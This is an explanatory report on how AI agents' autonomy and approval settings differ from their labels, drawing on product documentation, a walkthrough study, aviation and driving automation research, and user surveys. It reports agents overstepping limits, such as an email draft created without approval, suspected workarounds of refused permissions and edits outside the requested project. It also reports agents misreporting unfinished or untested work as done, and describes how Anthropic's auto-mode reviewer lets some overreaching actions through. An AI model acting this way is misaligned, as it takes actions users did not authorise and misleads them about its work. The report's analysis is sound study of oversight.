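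Some actions still need permission or are prohibited under "Skip all approvals". According to Anthropic's guide, the agent doesn't pause to ask in this mode and nothing checks its actions automatically. But the guide also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, such as entering sensitive information into a website, and others that Anthropic prohibits altogether, including purchases and permanent deletions. A user who read only the description of the mode would expect the agent to buy a train ticket when told to.

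In ChatGPT, one app can have two autonomy levels, because a user with a work account and a private account on the same service can set each separately. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT may refuse a sensitive action instead of showing an approval card, so even a user on "Always ask" may not get to decide whether the action goes ahead.

### Why one name means different things

"Auto" is the clearest example of a label that means different things in different products. In Claude Code and Claude in Chrome, an automatic reviewer decides what the agent may do. Posit's *Permissions & Trust* describes a similar default "Auto" mode for Posit's assistant. In the command-line documentation for Codex, however, the "Auto" preset has no automatic reviewer. The agent edits freely in the workspace and needs the user's approval for anything beyond it.

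Open WebUI, an interface for running several different agents, defines "auto" in yet another way, as letting the AI explore freely but change nothing on disk until the user agrees. When the agent is Claude Code, though, Open WebUI maps "auto" to "accept edits", the mode in which Claude Code changes files without asking. The two descriptions conflict unless Open WebUI adds its own check.

The names of settings that control when an agent asks for approval are no more consistent. "Ask for approval" in Codex lets the agent edit workspace files without asking, while Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before the same edit. Anthropic's products once used nearly the same phrase for opposite behaviours. In Claude Code, "don't ask" means the agent refuses any action that would have needed a prompt, whereas in Chrome, "Act without asking", the earlier name of "Skip all approvals", meant the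 agent acted without approval.

Part of the explanation is that the names describe different things. "Manual" and "Approve for me" describe who decides, "accept edits" describes a kind of action, and "Full access" describes the boundary on what the agent can access. Some names also refer to actions the agent can take without asking, while others refer to actions that make it stop and ask. In personal ChatGPT accounts, "Allow low-risk actions" refers to the actions that go ahead. For company workspaces, OpenAI lists an option called "Important actions", which refers to the actions that the agent asks about first. A person who had seen the first label could easily take the second to mean that the agent may perform important actions without asking.

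Users cannot always change an agent's autonomy setting by telling the agent what they want. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code software enforces permission rules, and that instructions to the model affect only what the model tries to do. If a user asks in chat for a different permission mode, the agent may well agree to check with them more often, and do so for a while, but the mode does not change.

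### Why Anthropic built auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as the main reason for auto mode: people who see many prompts stop paying close attention, and Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of them. Users could already avoid prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but takes work to configure and interferes with tasks that need the network. They could also turn off all prompts, which takes no work but offers no protection. Anthropic presents auto mode as a compromise between the two, with a second model that stops dangerous actions the user did not intend and lets the rest run.

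The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer toward a bad decision. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check examines whatever was flagged.

Anthropic tested this reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions and let through 17 per cent of the overstepping ones. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to an action it did not cover.

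The 17 per cent figure is rough. It represents about nine of 52 cases, and Anthropic collected those 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any cases that nobody noticed. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since the published test. It ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 then, and by November 2026 it usually ran on Sonnet 5.

Anthropic is fairly open with users about these limits. On the settings page, it warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety". In the Chrome guide, it advises users to stay close when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. According to the engineering post, auto mode is a large improvement for people who had turned off every check, but arguably a step back for those who read each prompt carefully. Auto mode was intended for the first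 group when it was optional. Sessions now start in it, so the second group gets it too unless they change the setting.

Besides changing who approves actions, auto mode encourages the model to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, which a user might not expect from the name. A user who relied on these questions to follow the agent's progress would get fewer of them.

### Five agents put to the test

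Documentation gives an agent's configured autonomy level, but someone has to run the product and watch it to find the effective level. Michael and Roesner did this between late May and early June 2026 with five agents: the Claude chatbot, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, Codex, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent for files and other work), and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote machine.

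They used a walkthrough, an established method for studying apps in which researchers work through a product as a user would. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account, looked through its menus, and granted a few permissions where the product offered any. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account made for the experiment and the desktop agents access to a folder. Then they gave each agent tasks that the settings should have allowed, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks in a fresh session under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission, tried the task again, and checked whether the menus showed the change. When a result surprised them, they repeated the procedure.

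The clearest mismatch was an email draft that the Claude chatbot created without explicit approval under the "Needs approval" setting. When asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from the user's request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the browser's log supports this one. A draft does little harm by itself, but the mismatch matters because the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted a prompt every time had no setting that guaranteed one.

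Once testers had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, they found no way to withdraw that access within the app. The app's warning suggested that starting a new task would end the permissions. A new session did start without them, but the earlier session stayed in the history and still had its access when reopened. As far as the testers could tell, permanently withdrawing access required using the operating system's controls, where those existed, or uninstalling the app.

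ChatGPT's chat and agent modes were at opposite extremes in asking for permission. In chat, every action covered by a permission policy needed explicit approval, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off or to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, they could not set any permission policy for the remote browser, and the agent did things there without asking, such as opening Gmail, that needed approval in chat. A user who had learned from chat that ChatGPT always asks would wrongly expect agent mode to ask too.

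Codex behaved as labelled. Its automatic review was an explicit option, off by default, and users could turn it off again at any time. The one reservation was that it applied to every tool in a session, so users couldn't choose automatic review for commands while approving email actions themselves.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely see or control. They argue that asking the user by default suggests a degree of control that the product doesn't always provide. The evidence supports this for the agents they tried, within limits that they acknowledge. All five products are closed, so they could observe behaviour but not its cause. The products also change quickly and may act differently from one run to the next. Five agents from two companies are a small sample, and a walkthrough can show a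 mismatch between an agent's label and its behaviour, but not how often it occurs or whether ordinary users would notice it.

At least one of the findings already looks out of date. In June 2026, a user posted *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions* on OpenAI's forum, asking for a way to give standing approval because ChatGPT requested confirmation for every small update to their notes. This matches what Michael and Roesner found. By September, OpenAI's documentation described several options for standing approval, including "Allow low-risk actions" and, for some accounts, "Always allow". OpenAI may have added these over the summer, but the options vary between accounts, so the accounts in question may not have had them yet.

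Michael and Roesner told Anthropic about the email draft in the Claude chatbot on 2 July 2026. Their paper mentions no reply or correction, though it cites pages they consulted as late as 7 October.

A wider survey suggests that the problem goes beyond two companies. *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (Zhang and Wang, CHI 2026) examined 18 web agents. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, it found permissions that were too coarse, options for withdrawing access that were missing or deceptive, and a gap between the authorisation users select while working with an agent and the broader authorisation that takes effect in the underlying system.

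ChatGPT's connected apps show how such a gap can arise even when the maker documents it plainly. A user who becomes uneasy about an app might change its setting from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask", which makes ChatGPT ask before it uses the account. But OpenAI explains that the change does not disconnect the app or cancel the access the user granted through the other service. To end that access, the user has to disconnect the account and may also need to unlink it on the other service.

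## What happened when pilots and drivers misjudged what their automation would do?

Pilots and drivers had trouble predicting their automation long before anyone used an AI agent. Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* dates the first reports of mode errors on modern flight decks to the late 1980s. Carmakers later sold partly automated cars to people with far less training than pilots, and researchers have surveyed those drivers' beliefs about the automation.

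### Mode error and automation surprise

A mode error is an action that suits one mode of a system but is taken while the system is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. Sarter and Woods (1993) describe mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine in their report for NASA, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. The person has to lose track of the mode, and the machine has to respond differently to the same action in different modes.

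An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. It can happen even if the operator hasn't touched anything, because a modern autopilot changes modes by itself when it reaches a target altitude or needs to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The operator's mistake may then be failing to step in. The outcome of a surprise may also be harmless. Automation surprise differs from delegation regret, which is dissatisfaction that an agent acted without authorisation even though it did the work well.

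Sarter and Woods studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Pilots can enter a whole route with target altitudes and speeds, or dial in a single target on a panel and choose a mode for reaching it. They can change altitude in at least five ways, and abbreviations on a display show which modes are active.

A questionnaire sent to 887 pilots at one airline received 135 replies. About two thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots who had a surprise to describe may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages are weak evidence about pilots in general. The incidents the respondents described are more informative.

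In one incident, air traffic control had a crew level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew didn't update the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which triggered an alert at air traffic control. The computer was still using the old cruise altitude, which the crew had forgotten, and nobody had pressed a wrong button during the descent.

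Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots hadn't commanded. For example, if a pilot selects a fixed rate of climb that is too steep to keep a safe airspeed, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate of climb can change dramatically.

Sarter also watched ten crews learn to fly the aircraft in fifteen simulator sessions. The pilots soon learned "recipes" for standard tasks, but many still had gaps in their understanding at the end of the course. For example, a pilot could describe how the automatic throttle behaves in a normal takeoff but struggle to apply this knowledge to an aborted one.

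Twenty pilots flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods added events to expose misunderstandings and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the group did much worse on less common tasks.

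| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Predict the mode labels that appear during takeoff | 5 named both of the important ones |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Leave the automatic approach mode after it has locked on to the runway signals | 7 knew no way to do it; another 7 gave at least one method that would not work |

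The first error matters because below 64 knots the automatic throttle keeps pushing towards takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers will move forward again. This result comes from what pilots said they would do, though, and some argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who didn't expect the levers to move would be ready to hold them back.

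There were also eleven occasions when a pilot entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it, so the aircraft carried on as before. This mistake may be familiar to people who have used AI agents. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would know to act on a new target.

Earl Wiener, another aviation researcher, summed up such difficulties in three questions that pilots ask about their automation: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods add a fourth, which is how the system got into its current mode. The pilots in the simulator had trouble even telling what the system was doing. When the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed, some took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. The display indicated the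 failure only by removing some of its markings, and people are slow to notice something missing.

Sarter and Woods blame both pilots' incomplete knowledge and displays that show too little, and argue that each makes the other worse. Pilots can't correct a mistaken belief about their automation if the display doesn't show them that the system behaved differently than they expected. They may also never discover the mistake if they keep to a few familiar methods. Some pilots were surprised by their own ignorance, and one said, "I never knew that I did not know this." If this is common, surveys in which people rate their own understanding of automation will underestimate how much they don't know.

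### The Air Inter accident near Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, describes how a mode error could have caused it.

The crew had planned to approach from one direction but accepted an approach from the other to avoid a delay. The controller guided them in to the left of the new approach line. They had little time to correct their course, extend the flaps, lower the landing gear and begin descending. The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

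On this aircraft, the pilots set the descent with a single knob, which they could push to switch between two modes. The number they dialled was an angle in degrees in one mode and a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute in the other. Either number appeared in the same window, so a 3.3-degree descent read "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute read "-33". A label nearby showed the active mode, but a pilot under pressure could easily check the digits and miss the decimal point and the label.

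The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, when the approach called for about 800. Around 30 seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch it. About 15 seconds later, the aircraft hit the ground. It had lost nearly 2,400 feet, compared with the 600 or so it would have lost at the normal rate.

French investigators could not establish with any certainty why the aircraft descended so steeply, according to FAA's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (2022), an English version of the inquiry's conclusions. They considered it "quite probable" that the crew had either misunderstood the vertical mode or set the wrong value, but did not choose between these explanations. They considered it "very improbable" that the control unit had malfunctioned.

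Later accounts can make the case sound more settled than it is. The regulator's summary says the inquiry found the mode error highly probable, but that passage omits that the same judgement also covered a wrongly set value. Sarter and Woods cite the crash as an example of what can happen when modes proliferate. It is a good example of a design that makes mode errors easy to make, but weaker evidence that one occurred.

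The investigators were more certain about why nobody corrected the descent. The two pilots communicated little and skipped many of the required checks. Both concentrated on lining up with the runway and left the height to the autopilot. The aircraft also had no system to warn them that the ground was close. The investigators concluded that the layout of the vertical controls made some errors more likely, especially under a sudden heavy workload.

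FAA's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (2022) shows that within a month of the crash, before its cause was certain, the French aviation authority had warned airlines about confusing the two modes. The display also changed, so that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute now reads "-3300", which a pilot can tell from "-3.3" without looking for the mode label.

### Who has to watch the road

Airlines train and test pilots on their automation, but most drivers learn about theirs from a salesperson, a manual or trial and error. SAE International, an engineering standards body, describes six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The table follows the summary in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers.

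| Level | What the system does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the driving | Everything |
| 1 | Helps with one part, such as steering or speed | The rest of the driving |
| 2 | Helps with several parts at once, such as steering and speed | Watch the road throughout and stay engaged |
| 3 | All the driving, including watching the road | Stand by to take over if the system fails or asks |
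| 4 | All the driving, in certain places or conditions | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | All the driving, everywhere | Nothing |

The most important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3, because at Level 3 the system, rather than the driver, is responsible for noticing danger. The two levels may feel the same on a clear motorway, since the car steers and controls its speed in both. But a driver who treats a Level 2 car as Level 3 expects it to ask them to take over, when it may give no warning before it reaches a situation it can't handle.

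This boundary is clearer than most on the general scales of automation because it specifies what the person must do. But drivers still need to know which side of it their car is on. All the systems in the surveys below are Level 2, so their drivers should always supervise them.

### What drivers believe about Level 2 systems

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers. The survey covered five Level 2 system names: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which Audi and Acura both used. Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, without the brand or any description, and said whether various activities would be safe while each system was on.

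People were most likely to call each activity safe when the system was named "Autopilot". According to IIHS, 48 per cent of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others. Responses to the other four names differed much less from one another.

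Because Teoh assigned the names at random and gave no other information, the differences are good evidence that a name alone can change what people think is safe. But few respondents had driven such a car, so the survey measured first impressions. Some may also have recognised "Autopilot" as Tesla's and been influenced by what they had heard about Tesla's cars.

Owners, who know much more about their system than its name, responded differently. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 200 regular users of Super Cruise, 202 of Autopilot and 202 of ProPILOT Assist. Of the Super Cruise users, 53 per cent felt comfortable letting the system drive without having to watch the road, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users. The 2024 journal version reports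 that all three groups said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than while driving unassisted.

Super Cruise users were more comfortable than Autopilot users, so the name can't be the whole explanation. How the system monitors the driver may also matter. At the time of the name survey, Super Cruise used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead, while the other four systems gave a warning if they didn't detect hands on the wheel. Drivers who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel could easily come to feel that the car needs less supervision. The groups also differed in age and gender. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, most Super Cruise owners were over 50, Autopilot owners tended to be younger, and most owners in both groups were men, while ProPILOT owners were more evenly mixed.

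Many of the owners also reported automation surprises, in which they suddenly had to take over because the system did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. The percentages show that many of these owners still felt comfortable looking away despite these surprises.

Neither survey asked directly what the car would do. A driver who says texting is safe may believe the system will handle any danger, or may accept more risk than the researchers would. A separate IIHS study came closer to testing understanding. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a Mercedes-Benz E-Class and said whether the speed and steering systems were active and, if not, why.

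Almost everyone could tell when the car had adjusted its speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most struggled to tell when it had failed to detect a vehicle that was still out of range, even if they had received a short briefing on the symbols. Most of those without the briefing also struggled to tell when the steering system was inactive, which the display showed by turning a green steering-wheel symbol grey. The briefing helped many people recognise this, but they often couldn't explain why. Like the pilots who missed the lost signal, the drivers had most trouble when the system had stopped doing something or had failed to detect something.

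Impressions people form from what they hear about a system can also persist after a first drive. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of information on consumer understanding of a partially automated driving system* describes an experiment with 90 drivers who had never driven a Level 2 car. Researchers briefly trained them on a real system under an invented name, then had them drive it. Many of the differences in understanding and confidence from before the drive persisted afterwards, and some grew. The Foundation concludes that information must be accurate and balanced, with enough emphasis on what the system can't do.

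More recent studies have followed drivers over several weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) builds on a four-week trial of a Volvo S90 with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. Later in that trial, volunteers were more likely to look at and handle other things when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

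Such behaviour doesn't always come from trusting the automation too much. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) found that drivers did more secondary tasks over time whether or not they were using automation, and suggests that they may have become comfortable multitasking in the research cars. In the same project's survey, though, drivers became more willing to hand over control and to drive without monitoring the automation closely as they gained experience.

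### The dispute over the name "Autopilot"

Owners who read Tesla's manual would know that the company describes Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature", but regulators questioned whether the name and the advertising gave buyers a different impression. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing was misleading, and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars in the state. In February 2026, the department announced that it would not impose the suspension, because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California.

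The finding concerned what the marketing would lead a consumer to believe, not whether the name caused any particular crash, which would be much harder to show. For example, a preliminary federal investigation of a fatal crash in Florida in March 2019 found that Autopilot was on and had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. That is consistent with too much trust in the system, but it doesn't show what the driver believed or whether the name played any part.

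### What carries over to AI agents

Some of the design problems carry over almost unchanged to AI agents. In 1990, another A320 crashed at Bangalore after the pilot selected a lower altitude. According to Sarter and Woods, because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, this action also activated a descent mode in which the engines went to idle. They infer that the pilot didn't expect a mode change, and the crew discovered it only ten seconds before impact. Claude Code has the same flaw, in that the effect of a familiar action depends on a condition the user may not have noticed. The key combination that normally leaves plan mode approves the plan if one is waiting.

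An agent that decides for itself when to ask for help may look like a Level 3 car because it sometimes asks, but the user has to watch it as they would a Level 2 car.

Other findings apply less well to AI agents. Cockpit automation has a finite set of modes and follows fixed rules, so a pilot could in principle learn what it will do next. An agent's tasks are open-ended, and its model may be inconsistent about when it asks the user. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* attributes mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and having difficulty with prediction. A status bar can show users which mode an agent is in, and documentation can explain that mode's rules, but neither lets users predict whether a model that decides for itself when to ask will do so in a given case.

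The cockpit studies don't establish that untrained users of agents make more of these mistakes than trained pilots do, though that may well be true. The pilots did well at routine tasks and failed mostly in rare situations, many of which would have left them little time to think. Someone who wants to know whether an agent will ask before deleting a file has a simpler question and often has time to look up the answer. But a pilot has to pass tests on the automation before flying passengers, while nobody checks whether an agent's user has read about its settings.

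Drivers are closer than pilots to ordinary agent users because they lack training, but their task is different. Someone in a Level 2 car should always watch the road, while many agents are meant to work while the user does something else. The percentage of drivers who feel comfortable not watching is therefore not an estimate of how many people trust agents too much. Agent users make a mistake when they look away because they expect the agent to stop and ask, but its settings let it continue.

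The evidence on names probably applies most to new users, who know little else about the product. Designers therefore have good reason to test a label such as "Auto" on people who haven't read the documentation. They can't predict from this evidence what those people will think the label means, because "Autopilot" had associations with aircraft and Tesla that a menu option in a coding tool may not have. The owner survey also suggests that a better name would not be enough if the product's everyday behaviour led people to stop checking.

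## How well can users tell what an agent will do without asking?

Sarter and Woods used a simulator to test what pilots knew about their autopilot. But most evidence about users of AI agents comes from asking them how well they understand the agent, and their answers don't show whether they can predict when it will ask before acting.

### What practitioners say they understand

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a follow-up survey of 115 practitioners to see whether a larger group recognised the same patterns. About three in five of the respondents had used AI assistants for a year or more.

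Survey respondents rated their understanding of agents higher than interviewees did. In the survey, 73.0 per cent claimed to fully understand how agents behave, 24.3 per cent claimed partial understanding, and one person claimed none. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The researchers warn that the two sets of answers are not directly comparable, because survey respondents chose from fixed options while interviewees answered in their own words, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. The format may explain part of the gap, since a person who would tick "full" on a short questionnaire may notice what they don't know when asked to explain how agents behave.

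The interviewees were most confident about what they could see. Some were less sure how tools like Claude Code decide what to do, how they use data, and when they ask for permission. Users can't tell how autonomous a tool is if they don't know when it asks for permission. Technical knowledge didn't always help. One interviewee understood the basic principles of machine learning but not what their code editor was doing "under the hood".

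Practitioners mostly built their understanding by reviewing the agent's work, often after it had finished. In the survey, 73.9 per cent checked the agent's changes by hand, 67.0 per cent read its logs or displayed reasoning, and 39.1 per cent used another tool or agent to check. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent reports doing something but doesn't show the changes. Reviewing gives users some basis for guessing what the agent will do next time, but comes too late to stop what it has already done.

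The survey also found that 62.6 per cent of respondents had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Together with the share who claimed full understanding, this means at least 41 of the 115 respondents both made that claim and had such doubts. The two answers can be compatible, and one respondent wrote that they understood the technical setup but still sometimes doubted the agent. The results suggest that many people who claim full understanding can't be sure what the agent is doing at a given moment.

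Eight of the 115 respondents said they had not noticed agents asking for permission. They may have used settings under which agents never ask, or they may have clicked through prompts without noticing them. The survey doesn't show which, and it ended for those eight before the questions about permissions.

### Self-rated against tested understanding

Users' ratings of their own understanding can't show whether they understand an agent's autonomy level, because there is no correct answer to compare the ratings with. If two people use the same agent in the same mode, and one expects it to ask before deleting a file while the other expects it to delete the file without asking, at least one of them is wrong, but both can select "full understanding".

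The question is also broad. "Agent behaviour" could mean the code an agent writes, the steps it takes, or the rule for when it asks. A developer who reads every line of the code may honestly claim full understanding without ever having thought about that rule. The researchers note that people typically overestimate their understanding of a topic.

Other studies of agent users share this limit. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had students rate how well they understood what an agent would do before it acted. Average ratings ranged from 3.20 to 4.00 out of 5 depending on the task, but the students made no predictions that could be checked. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they give their coding agents in different kinds of work. They caution that the reported frequencies reflect perceptions,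 not observed behaviour. A developer who reports close supervision may be using an agent that does a lot without asking.

Wu and colleagues first worded the question using Feng and colleagues' five user roles, which range from operator to observer. The three people who tried out the survey in think-aloud sessions found these options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. Three people are weak evidence, but if users struggle to say which role they have, that is a problem for a scale built around the user's role.

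People's descriptions of their own practice can also differ from what they do. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first instruction to the agent, even though some had just described the relevant risks in the interview. Only two noticed security problems that the task hadn't pointed out.

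One of these engineers chose a project-planning task because it was the kind of work he would give to AI "without any thought". Partway through, he was alarmed to realise that the agent could run scripts, which are files of commands for the computer to carry out. He said that the agent could do anything on his PC, and that he would stop it and inspect what had happened if he saw any sign of a script he hadn't asked for.

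He may have been wrong about where the scripts would run, since the researchers hosted the environment for the session, or he may have been thinking of his everyday work, where the danger would be real. Either way, he had learned what the agent could do but not whether it would ask first. His remark shows that a professional with four years' experience can start work with an agent without knowing something as basic as whether it will ask before acting, though one remark from one session doesn't show how many engineers would be equally surprised.

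Researchers can test understanding with questions that have right answers, as *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) did for code. Users who automatically accepted an agent's changes understood the resulting code less well than users who reviewed each file. The auto-accept group had only six people, and they had chosen to work that way, so the habit may not have caused the difference. The test covered only the code, but a similar one could also cover the agent's autonomy level.

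### The cues users go by

Users who haven't read the documentation can base their predictions on the setting's name, earlier prompts, any plan the agent displays, what the agent reports about itself, and its past behavior. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a usability study of people who had never used an agent, found that participants formed their understanding of the agent by reacting to outcomes, because the interface gave few clear signals in advance. Some misunderstood when and why they needed to take over from the agent.

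The name of an agent's autonomy setting is usually the first cue users see, and the least informative. Different products use the same name for different rules, and the name stays on the screen even when other settings change what the agent can do without asking.

Users learn more from prompts, but prompts are a biased sample of the agent's actions because they appear only when it asks. A user who sees a prompt before each of five commands may conclude that the agent asks about everything, without having learned whether it asks before deleting something. Users also learn little from prompts they don't read. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 per cent of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review.

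A lack of prompts is just as hard to interpret. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether it had instead switched to another, permitted method, which is often what a user would want after refusing a request.

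A displayed plan may not show whether the agent will wait for the user, and it can't include steps the agent decides on later. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. A plan that described only the requested change would not have shown the other changes.

A user can ask an agent whether it will check before deleting anything, but the answer may not match the permission rule or what the agent does later. Agents are unreliable even when reporting finished work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41 per cent of developers often saw agents claim to have completed a task when parts were missing or broken. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which draws on what people write about the open-source agent OpenClaw, includes a complaint that the agent reported an untested feature as working.

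Users could check such claims against a record of the agent's actions, but only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept or audited one. Users could also check them against the reasoning that the agent displays, but one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that it disappeared once the final answer arrived. Of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 42.1 per cent sometimes skimped on reading the reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or were given too much information.

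Past behaviour is probably the best of these cues because it shows what the agent does, not what a label or a promise suggests, but it is a reliable guide only while conditions stay the same. An agent that asked before deleting files last week may now be running on a different model or under a different setting, and the user may not know. One OpenClaw user complained that when a model returned an empty answer, the software switched to the next model on the user's list without showing an error. If the new model asks less often, the user's experience with the old one will mislead them.

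Users also know only part of what an agent has done. If it once deleted a temporary file without asking and nothing went wrong, they may never have found out, so the incident can't help them predict what it will do. They may also notice less of an agent's behaviour as they get used to it.

### When the agent works out of sight

Users can pick up many of these cues only if they are watching the agent or can at least see what happened. Some agents now work in the background or start subagents, which are other agents that each do part of the task. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* said "you can't really perceive" what subagents are doing or what instructions they are following.

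Suppose the folder-tidying agent gives the photographs to one subagent and the documents to another. The user sees a message that both have started and, a few minutes later, a summary. The document subagent has deleted the budget spreadsheet. The plan on the screen was the main agent's and may have listed only "sort documents". The main agent also writes the summary and may have only the subagent's report to go on, so an omission by either agent is enough to hide the deletion. The user has also gained no useful experience of the subagent, because they never saw it work.

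The user can still see the name of the setting, but now has to know whether the same rule applies to the subagents and whether a request from one of them would appear on the screen. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58 per cent rated tracking changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding.

Approval settings can have a similar effect even without subagents. One interviewee found individual permission messages easy to understand, but was no longer sure what the agent was doing after turning them off. The messages had evidently shown the interviewee what the agent was doing as well as providing a way to control it.

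### What people take "autonomous" to mean

Calling a system "autonomous" can shape what people believe about it. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with a total of 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The researchers varied whether the text described it as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both, or neither.

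In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently of others. In one example, it switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the other version, it could never turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. Participants rated how much Corion could control itself and set its own goals, and how much of a mind it had. They also answered questions about the moral treatment of AI, the harm it might do, and bans on advanced AI.

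In the first experiment, which varied only autonomy, participants rated Corion's autonomy at about 75 out of 100 when the text called it autonomous and about 12 when it didn't. Those who read about the autonomous Corion also attributed more of a mind to it, gave AI more moral consideration, and saw AI as more harmful. The effect on perceived harm was small but appeared in all three experiments that varied autonomy. Autonomy had no clear effect on support for bans.

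In the second experiment, participants read nothing about Corion's autonomy, and only the description of whether it could feel varied. Those who read that it had sensations and moods rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who read that it had none. In the later experiments, where participants also read whether Corion was autonomous, the descriptions of feeling had a much smaller effect on these ratings. People seem to infer autonomy from other human-like qualities when they aren't told about it directly. An agent with a warm, expressive manner might therefore seem more independent than a terse one with the same settings, though the experiments didn't test this on a real product.

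These results concern a different kind of belief from a user's prediction of what an agent will do. The experiments measured reactions to a description, and participants didn't have to predict whether Corion would ask before deleting a file. In a pilot study, participants ranked free will, independence from others, self-control, and making one's own choices among the core capacities of an autonomous being. An agent set never to ask for approval needs none of these, because it can carry out its user's instructions without having goals of its own. The results do give designers a reason to be careful with the word "autonomous", since "autonomous mode" may suggest to some people that an agent has a will of its own, when the designer only means that it won't show prompts.

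### What a test of users' predictions would measure

Searches of arXiv found no study that measures how accurately users predict when an agent will ask for approval, though one may exist elsewhere. Several related studies come close.

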